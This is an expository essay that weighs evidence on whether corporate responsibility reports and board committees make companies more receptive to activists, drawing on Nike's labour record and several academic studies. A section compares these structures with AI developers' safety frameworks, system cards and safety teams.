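# Whether corporate responsibility structures make companies more receptive to activist demands

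## What responsibility structures are and what counts as a concession

A responsibility structure is a lasting formal arrangement for handling a company's effects on society. The usual forms are a board committee, a regular public report and an officer in charge of the issue. Many companies create one after activists have campaigned against them. Researchers disagree about whether the company then grants more of what activists ask in the next campaign or only gets better at handling the activists. The disagreement also matters for AI developers, which have similar arrangements such as safety teams, advisory councils and published safety frameworks.

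Nike's history shows how such structures come about. Nike designs and markets shoes and clothes, but other companies make them in factories that Nike doesn't own. During the 1990s it faced repeated scandals over underpaid workers in Indonesia, child labour in Pakistan and poor conditions in China and Vietnam. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) recounts that Nike's managers at first refused any responsibility, saying the workers were not Nike employees. But in May 1998 the chairman, Philip Knight, told the National Press Club that the Nike product had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse".

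Accounts differ on when Nike first made a concession. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) dates its code of conduct for factories to 1999, after protests at more than 40 universities that held contracts with the company. The code actually dates from 1992, according to both Nike and the Fair Labor Association's *Nike, Inc. Assessment for Accreditation*, which also says that Nike created a compliance department in 1996. Nike therefore already had a code and staff to enforce it by the time of the university protests of the late 1990s.

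In 2001, Nike added a public report and a board committee. In the report, Nike (2001) admitted that its factory monitoring had missed extensive harassment in Indonesia and key parts of a labour dispute in Mexico. The opening letter by Philip Knight, the chief executive, announced the committee, headed by Jill Ker Conway, an academic and independent director. Four independent directors sat on it and met several times a year. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nike Board of Directors and CEO Philip H. Knight create corporate responsibility*, the committee was to review the company's practices and make recommendations to the full board, which made the final decisions. Some observers welcomed the report. Common Dreams' *We Blew It Nike Admits Mistakes Over Child Labor* (2001) reports that the main campaign groups, including Oxfam's NikeWatch and the Clean Clothes Campaign,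 said they were not convinced.

Researchers disagree about whether structures like Nike's report and committee make a company more receptive to later activists. McDonnell and her co-authors, who followed 300 large US companies, think they do, because the structures give outsiders information and make particular directors answerable. Sceptics think the structures absorb criticism, either because the company adopts them for appearance and leaves its work unchanged (symbolic adoption) or because they draw critics into its procedures and weaken their opposition (co-optation). A company that visibly responds to pressure may also attract more of it. Or the structures may have no effect and merely mark companies that were already willing to concede (selection).

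Nike's own record can't settle whether its committee made the company more receptive to activist demands. McDonnell and colleagues report that Nike had conceded to all but two of the social-issue proposals its shareholders submitted over twenty years. Counting back from 2015, that period begins in 1995, well before the committee existed, and the figure does not separate the years before the committee from the years after.

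### How activists press a company

Scholars of business and politics use the term private politics for attempts to change a company's conduct by pressing the company directly. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, contrast it with lobbying legislatures and going to court. Activists cannot order a company to change, but they can make refusal damaging to it or agreement attractive.

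A boycott asks customers to stop buying. Earlier research suggests that boycotts work largely through bad publicity, and they usually fail. Of the 210 boycotts that McDonnell and colleagues counted against the companies in their study, 22.4% ended in a concession. A protest seeks the same publicity without needing customers to change their habits. Literary Hub's *The Student Movements That Went Toe-to-Toe With Nike* describes pickets and news cameras turning up together when Nike opened new shops in the late 1990s.

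Activists can use a company's own rules by submitting a shareholder proposal, which is a written resolution for a vote at the annual meeting. During the years covered by the 2015 study, anyone who had held $2,000 of stock for a year could submit one. Such proposals almost never win. Of the 1,181 that shareholders put to the 250 largest US companies between 2006 and 2014, four got a majority, and even a majority seldom binds the directors. Activists submit them to make management consider the subject and to get it into the news, which is why People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, an animal rights group, held stock in over 80 companies by 2010.

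Employees can also petition their employer. They need neither stock nor a following among customers, and they know how the company works better than outsiders do, but they risk their jobs and prospects. A legal complaint is a borderline case of private politics because it involves a court, but activists use it alongside the other tactics, and a company can settle by changing its practices. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Nike had to defend itself in a case about sweatshop labour and false advertising that reached the US Supreme Court in 2003.

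Some activist groups cooperate with companies, offering expertise and an endorsement. Baron and colleagues argue that such groups get more out of a company when a harsher group is threatening it. Their example is Staples, the office supplies chain, which agreed to work with Greenpeace on monitoring a paper supplier's forest pledge while the Rainforest Action Network picketed its stores. They also point out that farsighted companies regulate themselves before any campaign begins. This makes concessions hard to count, because a company that gives way early enough never receives a demand.

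### Where the idea of a corporate opportunity structure comes from

The usual explanation for why activists make progress with one company and not another borrows from the study of movements against states. Political sociologists looked to governments for part of the reason similar movements flourish in one country or decade and fail in another. Mena and Waeger (2014), in *Activism for Corporate Responsibility*, define a political opportunity structure as the structural and cultural characteristics of regulatory institutions that enable or constrain activists. A law passed for one group can change this structure for another. The civil rights movement, largely by accident, created opportunities for the women's movement when Congress included women among the classes protected by the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

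In the 2000s researchers applied the idea to companies. Sarah Soule's 2009 book on contention and corporate responsibility is often cited. McDonnell and her co-authors, who include Soule, draw on it to describe two layers, a company's internal politics and the limits that regulators and courts impose on it. Shareholder proposals involve both. A company that wants to keep a proposal off the ballot must ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, for permission. The regulator therefore limits how closed a company can be, though a company may be more open than the rules require.

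Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014), in *CEO Ideology as an Element of the Corporate Opportunity Structure*, added the chief executive's politics as a factor. They studied when lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender employees formed groups at major companies between 1985 and 2004, when doing so was risky, and inferred each chief executive's politics from political donations. Groups were more likely to form under liberal chief executives, especially where the chief executive had more power, where the workplace was more conservative, and while the movement was young. On this account, employees treat the chief executive's politics as a sign of how safe it is to speak up.

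Briscoe and colleagues define the corporate opportunity structure as the attributes that make a company a more or less attractive target for activists. Other writers also include whatever makes activism likely to succeed once it starts. A company can be an attractive target even if activism against it is unlikely to succeed. In the 2015 data, the companies that fought shareholder proposals hardest were also the ones that activists targeted most, with boycotts as well as proposals. These companies were bigger and more often in the news, which may be enough to explain why activists targeted them.

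Industries and campaigners have set up private bodies that write standards for many companies at once, and Mena and Waeger argue that these bodies give activists opportunities beyond those within any single company. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth pressed Tesco, the British supermarket chain, to join a body setting standards for palm oil. Tesco joined, but four years later the group withdrew its support and called the body a "smokescreen". Mena and Waeger's paper is theoretical. It predicts, but does not test, that radical groups will target companies that have signed up to strict standards, because these groups judge conduct in absolute terms, while moderate groups will target companies that lag behind. In banking, the Rainforest Action Network targeted only Citigroup over its project lending, but Citigroup and three other banks responded with a common standard, the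 Equator Principles, which 80 banks had adopted a decade later.

The most important of these features here are the ones activism can change. Campaigners cannot make a company smaller or less famous, and they rarely choose its chief executive, but they can damage its reputation and pressure it into creating a committee. After 2001 Nike was as large and well known as before, but it had four directors whom critics could name when something went wrong. If such changes last, a campaign that fails to win its demands may still help the next one, which would not be true if only the fixed features affected how companies respond.

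### Access, promises, changes and harm

People who say a campaign "worked" may mean several things, and a responsibility structure could plausibly lead to some of them without the others.

The smallest concession is access, where a company lets activists put their case. Until 2009 the regulator allowed companies to exclude shareholder proposals about environmental risk, and Mead Corporation and Willamette Industries kept such proposals off the ballot in 2001. General Electric in 1998 and Eastman Kodak in 1999 could have tried to do the same, but they let the vote go ahead. They gave their shareholders a hearing but conceded nothing else.

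A company goes further when it promises to act. Gillette received a proposal of this type in 2003 and agreed to it, and the shareholders withdrew it before the meeting. Most of the research uses "concession" to mean a company's agreement to do some or all of what activists demanded, whether or not it later does it. McDonnell and colleagues count a withdrawn proposal as a sign of receptivity, a proposal that goes to a vote as neutral, and an attempt to exclude one as resistance. Their measure therefore tracks access and promises, and they leave the question of whether the promises improved anything to later research.

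Nike's timber policy shows how far a promise can be from its fulfilment. In June 1997 a forest campaign group asked Nike to stop buying wood and paper made from old-growth trees. In July 1998 Nike adopted a policy that promised to do so, and to prefer certified wood "where price and availability allow". Three years later Nike still listed measuring its paper use as a goal. The case also bears on selection, because Nike made this concession three years before it had a responsibility committee.

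A carried-out change is something the company does differently in practice. Nike made substantial changes of this kind. By the mid-2000s it employed 90 compliance staff in 21 countries, and its most thorough factory audit took 48 hours.

Locke and colleagues found mixed evidence in Nike's own files on whether the workers were better off. In 117 factories that Nike audited in depth a second time, the average score rose from 64 to 70 out of 100. But Nike's local compliance managers also gave each factory a letter grade, and among 763 factories with more than one grade, 42% kept the same grade, 36% got a lower one and 22% got a higher one. Compliance staff suggested in interviews that suppliers had learned how to pass the audit, by preparing their documents and perhaps coaching their workers, and that the local managers were not fooled. Scores were higher where Nike's production and purchasing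 staff visited more often, which may mean that ordinary business contact helped more than inspection did, though a correlation can't prove it.

At least one promise made in response to a demand may have reduced harm. After Knight promised in 1998 to bring factory air up to US standards, Nike's contractors replaced toxic solvents, and Nike said in its 2001 report that more than 200,000 footwear workers had safer factories as a result. This account of the changes comes from the company itself.

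### The counterparts at AI developers

An AI developer's safety framework is a published document that lists which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what safeguards it will apply at each level. A system card is released with a particular model and describes how the developer tested it and the results. The table pairs these and other arrangements with the older structures they most resemble.

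| At an AI developer | Older structure | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Responsibility report | A report describes the past year. A framework says what the company will do if a model reaches some level of capability, which makes it closer to Nike's code of conduct. Nike's code, however, bound its suppliers, and a framework binds the company that wrote it. |
| System card | Responsibility report | It covers one product and follows the release schedule, not the calendar, so readers may struggle to compare one year with the next. |
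| Safety team and head of safety | Responsibility or compliance officer | Nike's compliance staff inspected other companies' factories. A safety team works on its employer's own product, and some of its research also makes that product more useful. |
| Safety committee | Board committee | The match is close only if independent directors sit on it. A committee of executives reviews its own members' decisions. |
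| Advisory council | Board committee | Its members have no vote on the board and no legal duties as directors. |

Activists also have different ways to apply pressure. If a developer's shares do not trade publicly, an outsider cannot buy $2,000 of stock to put a proposal on its ballot, so more of the pressure has to come from employees, customers and the press. Harm is also harder to observe. A journalist could photograph a child stitching footballs in Pakistan, but much of the harm that safety frameworks address has not happened. An outsider can at best check whether the developer ran the tests and applied the safeguards it promised, and infer from that whether anyone is safer.

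## The case that responsibility structures make companies more receptive

The main evidence that responsibility structures help later activists is the 2015 study by McDonnell and colleagues. They think a company may become easier to influence even if it creates a committee or starts publishing a report purely to protect itself, because the committee and the report outlast the campaign that prompted them.

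Activism can also change a company without any such structure. In 2011 shareholders asked McDonald's to replace its foam cups. Their resolution failed, but McDonald's began using paper cups in its US restaurants within two years, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015), an article from the business school where McDonnell's co-author Brayden King teaches. In that case one demand led to one change, whereas McDonnell and colleagues describe a slower process in which activists may not get what they asked for but still make the company more open to later activists.

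### How a defensive measure could open a company up

The process starts when activists damage a company's reputation. A boycott brings bad publicity, and a shareholder proposal can make analysts and investors see the company as riskier. Executives can answer one campaign with a press release, but when the campaigns keep coming, they start to look for a permanent way to manage the company's image.

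At this point companies adopt what McDonnell and colleagues call a social management device, a structure or practice that helps a company manage and promote its social image. The study covers two such devices, a responsibility report, which gives outsiders more information, and a board committee, which gives some insiders a duty to oversee social responsibility. Either one helps the next activists, and the company agrees to more of their demands. If their campaign leads to another device, the process repeats.

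McDonnell and colleagues accept that executives may create many of these structures for show, but they disagree with the sceptics about what happens once other people start using them.

A report helps activists by showing what the company regards as its priorities, which they can then compare with its conduct. They can quote the company's own target and ask why it missed it, instead of first having to prove that there is a problem. The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that governments may become more receptive to activists in a similar way. Its examples include the US Hate Crime Statistics Act of 1990, which provided for the collection of data on hate crimes but did not make them an offence.

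Producing a report may also change who works at the company. King told Kellogg Insight that these documents often run to 200 or 300 pages and require expertise the company did not have before, so it has to hire people who know the field, and "in many cases they're bringing in former activists". King thinks the work creates a group inside the company who believe in the cause and want their employer to take it seriously. This is a plausible account of how the people who ordered a public relations exercise could lose control of it. But King gave no figures, and the study has no data on who wrote the reports.

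A committee makes a few named directors responsible for a subject such as factory conditions. Otherwise the whole board shares the blame for a factory scandal, and no director is singled out. Committee members hear about the subject regularly and critics know whom to blame, so these directors have a personal reason to deal with complaints before they become scandals. According to McDonnell and colleagues, many of them come from charities and other non-profit organisations, which may make them readier to listen.

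Some evidence suggests that shareholders blame these directors. Members of responsibility committees get fewer votes when their company has had bad news about its social conduct, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How do shareholder votes enhance a company's CSR performance?*. But directors may keep their seats despite getting fewer votes, and this finding doesn't show that they concede more to activists to avoid losing votes.

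### How the researchers measured receptivity

McDonnell and colleagues randomly sampled 300 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, at some point between 1993 and 2009. They included only companies founded before 1990 so that they could follow every one from the start. They found the 210 boycotts in news databases, and the social-issue shareholder proposals in the archive of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of religious and other investors that has coordinated such proposals since 1971. The average company received a proposal about every two years and faced a boycott about every sixteen years.

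The researchers found reports in the database of the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets standards for them, and found committees by reading what companies told shareholders before each annual meeting. They counted any board committee whose description mentioned social responsibility, social policy, public policy or the environment, so some had a much wider remit than Nike's. The share of companies with a committee rose from about 13% to 28% over the period, and the share with a report rose from almost zero to 26%. McDonnell and colleagues did not record whether a company had an officer in charge of responsibility, so their results apply only to reports and committees.

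Boycotts are a poor guide to receptivity because news reports usually reveal only whether the company gave in, not whether it ignored the boycott or fought it. Shareholder proposals leave a fuller record, which shows whether the company agreed to act, merely allowed a vote, or asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for permission to exclude the proposal.

The researchers used these responses to score each company in each year. P is the number of proposals that shareholders withdrew after the company agreed to act, N is the number the company challenged at the SEC, and V is the total number it received, including those that went to a vote.

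| Case | Receptivity score |
|---|---|
| P is greater than N | (P² − PN) / V² |
| P equals N | 0 |
| N is greater than P | (PN − N²) / V² |

Suppose a company receives five proposals, agrees to three, challenges one and lets one go to a vote. Then V is 5, P is 3 and N is 1, and the score is (9 − 3) / 25, or 0.24. If the company had also agreed to the one it challenged, the score would have been 16 / 25, or 0.64. Scores range from −1 for a company that challenges every proposal to 1 for a company that agrees to them all.

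The formula comes from research on newspapers, where it measures how favourable or hostile coverage is. When P is greater than N, it effectively multiplies the share of proposals the company agreed to by how far agreements outnumber challenges. A company that puts nearly everything to a vote therefore scores close to zero. Many companies received no more than one proposal in a year, and with a single proposal the score can only be 1, 0 or −1.

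For years without a proposal, the researchers carried over the company's last score, reasoning that activists judge a company by how it treated earlier activists. The results were similar when they entered zero for those years or left them out. The score is valid only if withdrawals reflect real agreements, but according to *Who Withdraws Shareholder Proposals and Does It Matter?*, managers sometimes offer a symbolic change just large enough to satisfy the sponsor.

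### Campaigns and the adoption of structures

The first half of the argument is that campaigns lead companies to adopt responsibility structures. McDonnell and colleagues compared companies that were similar in size, press coverage, status, financial performance, industry and reputation for responsibility. Each additional boycott or proposal in the previous year multiplied the odds that a company would publish its first responsibility report by about 1.16, and the odds that it would create its first responsibility committee by about 1.26.

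These effects are small for a single challenge because adoption was rare. In an average year, fewer than 2% of companies without a report published their first one. But if each challenge raises the odds at the same rate, five extra challenges in a year would roughly double the odds of a report and triple the odds of a committee. The estimate for reports is less certain than the estimate for committees. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if one assumes in advance that challenges cannot make a report less likely.

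Reports were also becoming more common regardless of what activists did. Each passing year multiplied the odds of a first report by about 1.28, more than an additional activist challenge did. Committees show no clear similar trend once the other factors are controlled for, so a committee may be a better sign than a report that a company was responding to pressure.

The kind of pressure seems to matter too. When the researchers separated the two tactics, proposals predicted reports, with about 21% higher odds for each extra proposal, and boycotts predicted committees, with about 65% higher odds for each extra boycott. They suggest this is because companies publish information to reassure investors worried by proposals, and set up committees to deal with critics before a grievance leads to another boycott. But proposals also predicted committees when the researchers analysed both structures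 together.

Most of these structures seem to have been the companies' own idea of how to respond to activists, rather than something activists had asked for. Shareholders asked for a responsibility report, or a fuller one, in 194 proposals, but only three companies published their first report in the year after receiving such a proposal. No shareholders proposed a committee.

McDonnell and colleagues tested whether campaigns lead companies to create responsibility structures, but not whether those structures then attract more campaigns.

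### What changed after companies adopted them

To test the second half of the argument, the researchers used the factors above to estimate how likely each company was to adopt a structure in a given year. They paired each company that adopted one with the most similar company that had not, which gave 77 pairs for reports and 44 for committees. They then compared how receptivity changed in the two companies from the year before adoption to the year after, a method called difference-in-differences. The pairing can account only for differences that the researchers had recorded.

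On a scale from −1 to 1, companies that adopted a report gained 0.232 relative to their counterparts, and companies that adopted a committee gained 0.261. Each gain is about half the standard deviation of the scores, which was 0.47. Among companies that receive one proposal a year, a gain of this size would result if about one in four moved up a step, from challenging the proposal to allowing a vote or from allowing a vote to agreeing.

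The table gives the estimates, adjusted for size, press coverage and the other factors. The last column is the sum of the previous two and shows how the adopters themselves changed.

| Structure | Measured until | Pairs | Change at similar companies | Adopters' gain on them | Adopters' own change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 1 year after | 77 | −0.166 | 0.232 | +0.066 |
| Committee | 1 year after | 44 | −0.126 | 0.261 | +0.135 |
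| Either | 1 year after | 121 | −0.147 | 0.232 | +0.085 |
| Either | 2 years after | 100 | −0.113 | 0.154 | +0.041 |
| Either | 3 years after | 85 | −0.108 | 0.228 | +0.120 |
| Either | 4 years after | 73 | −0.136 | 0.212 | +0.076 |

The gain was still between 0.15 and 0.23 two to four years after adoption, which counts against the idea that companies adopt a structure and make a few concessions during the same brief period of goodwill. The later estimates are based on fewer pairs, presumably because companies that adopted a structure near the end of the period had too few years of data left.

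But in most of these comparisons, more than half of the gain comes from the similar companies becoming less receptive. The adopters' own scores rose only a little, and the researchers report no test of whether that rise could be chance. So the result is better described as structures keeping companies about as receptive as before while similar companies became less so. That still helps activists, who would rather face a company that has stayed the same than one that has started fighting every proposal. But it is a smaller change than "more receptive" suggests, or than Nike's history might lead one to expect.

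Two other findings support the view that the structures themselves made companies more receptive. Companies that were already receptive were no more likely than others to adopt a report or a committee, and the two companies in a pair did not differ significantly in receptivity before adoption. If the structures were only a sign that a company was already willing to concede, adopters would probably have been more receptive beforehand.

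The researchers also considered whether the adopters had become more responsible in general, which might explain both the new structure and the concessions. They repeated the comparison using an outside agency's ratings of each company's social conduct instead of the receptivity score, and found no significant difference. They take this as evidence that the structure caused the change in receptivity. The same result slightly weakens the case that receptivity leads to better conduct.

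Their data end in 2009, and companies' treatment of proposals has varied since. Ballotpedia's *Shareholder proposal withdrawals drop to 10-year low (2024)* (2024) reports that fewer shareholders withdrew their proposals in that year's season than in any of the previous ten. This probably means that companies and shareholders reached fewer agreements, even though responsibility reports and committees were much more common than in 1993. A responsibility structure may still make a company more receptive than its peers, even when companies in general become less receptive.

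### Later evidence on disclosure

Other researchers have since found better evidence that activists can get companies to disclose information. Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021), in *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*, studied 265 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, between 2010 and 2016. They counted how many of three kinds of climate risk each company disclosed in the annual survey of large companies run by CDP, a London non-profit: risks from regulation, physical risks such as floods, and other risks such as damage to reputation. On average, companies disclosed 2.2 of the three.

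The year after receiving an environmental proposal, companies disclosed an average of about 0.1 more kinds of risk (an increase of 4.6%), or roughly one more kind for every ten proposals. The researchers compared each company with itself in other years, so permanent differences between companies can't explain the result.

Activists might still have picked companies that were about to disclose more anyway. To address this, Flammer and colleagues relied on waves of five or more identical proposals that an investor sent to different companies in one season. An investor who does this is probably following a general policy rather than reacting to news about one company. With this method, the estimated effect was about 0.35, more than three times the original estimate. The new estimate is less precise, but it makes it hard to argue that the original result came only from activists choosing easy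 targets.

Proposals from institutional investors such as pension funds had a clear effect, especially those from investors that tended to hold shares long term. Proposals from individuals, unions and religious groups had a smaller effect, possibly zero. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that only institutional investors matter.

ExxonMobil changed its position on climate disclosure under shareholder pressure. In 2017, it fought a proposal that it disclose how climate change could hurt its business. The vote was not binding, but 63% of shareholders supported the proposal, and later that year Exxon agreed to disclose the information.

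Investors seem to value disclosure. Share prices rose by about 1% more than expected in the three weeks around it, although Flammer and colleagues caution that disclosure may not have caused the rise. If investors reward disclosure, companies have a reason to continue it after the activists have gone, which would help explain why reports last.

This supports the step from pressure to disclosure in McDonnell and colleagues' account, but Flammer and colleagues did not examine whether the companies that disclosed more then conceded more. The disclosed information also differs from what a campaigner might want. A company reporting on its climate risks explains how floods or new laws could harm its business, but may leave out much of the harm it does to others.

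### Committees, conduct and kept promises

The evidence on committees covers many more companies. *Corporate Social Responsibility Committee* (Chu, Li and Zou, 2025) uses data on over 18,000 listed companies in 71 countries from 2002 to 2018. Companies were more likely to set up a board committee voluntarily if socially conscious institutions owned more of their shares, if their competitors had one, or if their country had made responsibility reporting compulsory. This pattern fits the idea that companies create committees under outside pressure, though these pressures are gentler than a boycott.

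Companies that set up a committee later had lower carbon emissions and fewer employee injuries. They also introduced more policies, training and reporting on social matters, which suggests how a committee might affect the rest of the company. The results held when Chu and colleagues compared each company with a similar one in the same country and industry that never had a committee. In India and South Africa, where the law required some form of committee, the researchers found no significant link with emissions or injuries. They conclude that committees work when companies choose them after weighing the costs and benefits. But the same pattern would appear if the companies that chose committees were going to improve anyway.

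Not every study finds that committees improve conduct. *The New Governance Role of Corporate Board* (Shen, Xu and Yu, 2023) found that large and medium-sized US companies with a dedicated committee got better ratings from outside agencies but did not break environmental and social regulations significantly less often. Both sets of results can be right, because emissions, injuries and violations are different outcomes.

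The structures also have to last to help later activists. No company in McDonnell and colleagues' sample gave up a report or committee once it had one. In the international data, 1.7% of companies dissolved their committee. Only about one company in ten had a committee at any time, so a noticeable minority of committees must have disappeared.

McDonnell and colleagues left open whether companies kept their promises, but there is other evidence that activists can obtain real changes. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2026), in *The real effects of environmental activist investing*, used records of individual chemicals at individual plants and found that companies cut their emissions after environmental investors targeted them, and that air quality near the plants improved. The companies cut emissions by spending more on pollution control and changing how they worked, at some cost to their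 profits, rather than by closing plants or producing less. They also responded to the investors' particular demands. These findings suggest that concessions can lead to real action, but they do not show whether companies with a report or committee were better at keeping their word.

Even a receptive company may struggle if activists want many different things. Bams, van der Kroft and Maas (2026), in *Heterogeneous stakeholder pressure*, distinguished US companies whose responsibility work produced results from those that had mostly policies and targets. Companies were less likely to be among those with results after receiving proposals on a wide range of issues or from a wide range of groups. A typical increase in either kind of variety lowered the proportion with results by seven to eight percentage points. Managers have limited money and attention, so when they must respond to everyone,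 they may do a little on each issue without addressing any of them thoroughly.

The effect was weaker where managers or investors were already inclined towards responsibility, and where activists worked together. This suggests that activists who target a newly receptive company after an earlier campaign will gain more if they agree on what to ask for.

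## The case that responsibility structures absorb criticism

A company can agree to more of what activists ask without changing more. Sceptics think a responsibility structure can produce agreements and quieten complaints while the company carries on much as before. Some explain this as symbolic adoption and others as co-optation.

### Structures that exist because people expect them

The classic sociological account of symbolic adoption, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), tries to explain why organisations had so many offices, programmes and written procedures when researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. It argues that many of these structures exist because society expects a proper organisation to have them. An organisation with the expected departments looks careful and modern, and finds it easier to get loans, donations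 and investment, whether or not the departments achieve anything. For example, once laws, unions and public opinion treated pollution and safety as problems with their own experts, organisations set up programmes for them.

Structures chosen this way can disrupt the work if managers enforce every rule, and measuring the results might create a public record of failure. So organisations practise what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They keep the structure, let staff work as they need to, and avoid checking whether the work follows the structure. Goals stay vague, inspection becomes a formality, and nobody collects the figures that would show whether a programme works. Hospitals, in their example, try to ignore information on cure rates. None of this requires anyone to lie, and a responsibility department could be full of sincere, busy people and still have no influence on what the company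 buys or makes.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where outsiders find results hard to judge. For example, it is much harder to judge how well a school has taught someone than to inspect a car. A company's effect on society is closer to the school's case, so the theory has some force here. But Meyer and Rowan drew many of their examples from schools and hospitals and did not test the theory. They explain how a committee could exist without changing what a company does, but they don't show how many committees are like this. Nike fits the theory only partly, because it kept unflattering grades of its factories.

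Lauren Edelman, who studied how organisations respond to law, applied similar ideas to American employers. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but did not clearly define it. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarises Edelman's 1992 article, employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, and they responded by creating new offices and positions. Edelman thought this response was likely whenever a law is vague, regulates procedures and is weakly enforced. Employers tended to copy solutions that had survived or avoided a legal challenge elsewhere.

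In 1999 Edelman and two co-authors examined internal grievance procedures. Employers came to believe that having a procedure would protect them in court, even if it did little about discrimination. The belief became partly true when some courts accepted the procedures as evidence of reasonable effort, which meant that employers had helped set the standard that judges applied to them.

In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman and other colleagues later tested how far judges went along with this by analysing a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures, especially when the employee had little power or the judge had to rule on something about the employer that nobody could observe. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (2015), which Edelman co-wrote, reports that employers were much more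 likely to win when judges took a structure as a sign of fairness without examining it. The structures may not account for all of that advantage, because judges may cite them more readily in cases that the employee would have lost anyway.

The same reasoning came up in the Supreme Court in March 2011, during a sex discrimination case against Walmart. According to Contexts' *Policies in Practice*, Chief Justice John Roberts asked whether managers' discretion could harm women as a class if the company had "a very clear policy in favor of equal treatment".

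Activists mostly have to persuade investors, journalists and rating agencies rather than judges, but these audiences may make the same inference. That would explain why Shen and colleagues found that companies with a committee had better ratings but not significantly fewer violations. If raters reward the committee itself, a company can escape criticism without changing its conduct. Chu and colleagues' results for voluntary committees suggest that not all committees are symbolic, but they found no clear benefit where the law required a committee, which is closer to what one would expect from Edelman's work.

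### Co-optation and reform

Most later work on co-optation starts from Philip Selznick's 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority. The federal government created the authority in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region of the American South. The authority needed the support of local interests that could have opposed it, so it ran much of its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges and their advisers. These advisers had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby that mainly represented better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation takes outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence.

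The agency got the support it needed, but the colleges and their allies also changed its policies. It backed away from keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership, and it sided with them against other federal farm agencies. Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, which gives outsiders a visible role without power, from informal co-optation, which quietly shares power with people strong enough to demand it. A company that invites campaigners onto a panel is usually closer to formal co-optation. If Selznick is right, whether the critics change the company depends more on what they could do to it if they walked out than on the invitation.

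The sociologist Alexa Trumpy's 2008 work on co-optation and corporate reform helps distinguish reform, in which a company changes its conduct towards what the activists wanted, from co-optation, in which it brings the activists' interests into line with its own goals. The two can look alike from outside because both can lead to a joint announcement and an end to the protests.

McDonald's work with the Environmental Defense Fund looks like reform. The two began working together in 1990 to reduce waste from the company's restaurants, and the Rotman School of Management's *Friend or foe?* reports that the project eliminated 30% of it.

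Coca-Cola is harder to classify. *The Allies Of Others* (Odziemkowska, 2019), a doctoral thesis on relations between companies and environmental groups, describes how Greenpeace campaigned against the company in the late 1990s over hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Coca-Cola began working with Greenpeace on refrigeration technology, and Greenpeace stopped campaigning against it over air emissions and climate change. If the company was replacing the gases, Greenpeace had good reason to drop that complaint. But that would not explain Greenpeace's silence on the company's other emissions, and co-optation is one possible explanation.

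### How dialogue could soften demands

When a company co-opts critics through dialogue, it chooses whom to invite. *Best of frenemies* (2024), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, advises managers to partner with activist groups "before their ire is trained on you" and to pick recognisable names. Some companies already seem to think this way. Odziemkowska quotes a representative of the World Wildlife Fund (WWF) who said that the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble "needed WWF to ensure that they're not attacked by NGOs" over the wood pulp it bought. Public dialogue can also serve a company. De Bakker, den Hond and colleagues (2013), in *Social Movements, Civil Society and Corporations*, point to professionals who use public deliberation forums to shift opinion in favour of their corporate clients.

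The two sides then have to agree on a problem to work on. They will tend to choose one the company is willing to discuss, and may drop the group's other demands. Temple University's *Aligning Activist and Corporate Incentives* (2022) summarises research that shows how this might happen, based on activists whom campaign groups placed inside companies to work on sustainability. Companies that strongly supported the work gave activists resources but had fixed opinions about the problem and its solutions, while companies that had not made up their minds gave them more freedom but less help. *Embedded Activism to Develop Climate Solutions* (2025) makes the related argument that a company's earlier work on an issue constrains what activists can do there. Activists may therefore find it easy to get into a company with a mature responsibility programme but hard to change what it does.

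Confidentiality and money can tie an activist group more closely to a company. If the company shares unpublished figures in confidence, the group learns more but can't use the information in a campaign. A group that accepts the company's money also risks losing it if it criticizes the company. The Sierra Club, a large US environmental group, faced accusations of "sleeping with the enemy" after it accepted a donation from Chesapeake Energy, a gas producer. Dorothea Baur and Hans Peter Schmitz argued in 2012 that demands for accountability can strengthen these ties. Watchdogs press charities to account for their spending, companies want partnerships that help their business, and a group trying to satisfy both may lose the independence it needs to change how the company behaves.

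A partnership also ties the group's reputation to the company's. Groups that had worked with BP before its oil spill received fewer contributions afterwards, according to research by McDonnell and Elizabeth Pontikes described in Chicago Booth's 2017 review. A scandal at a corporate partner could therefore cost a group money, which gives the group a reason to prefer that nobody starts one.

This may lead the group to soften its demands and to discourage other groups from targeting the company. One executive McDonnell interviewed expected that if the company worked with People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), and Greenpeace then threatened it, PETA would tell Greenpeace to "back off, they are one of the good guys". Another hoped that when activists threw rocks, "they'll be hurled at someone else and not at us". These remarks show what some executives want from a partnership, but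 not that activists do what they want.

The last step is a split between moderate groups that work with the company and radical groups that refuse. A company might welcome this split, but the radicals can attack the partnership. When Pollution Probe, a Canadian environmental group, agreed to certify a grocery chain's products, Greenpeace held demonstrations and handed out satirical leaflets at the stores. The Organic Consumers Association dismissed Starbucks' work with Conservation International as "greenwash".

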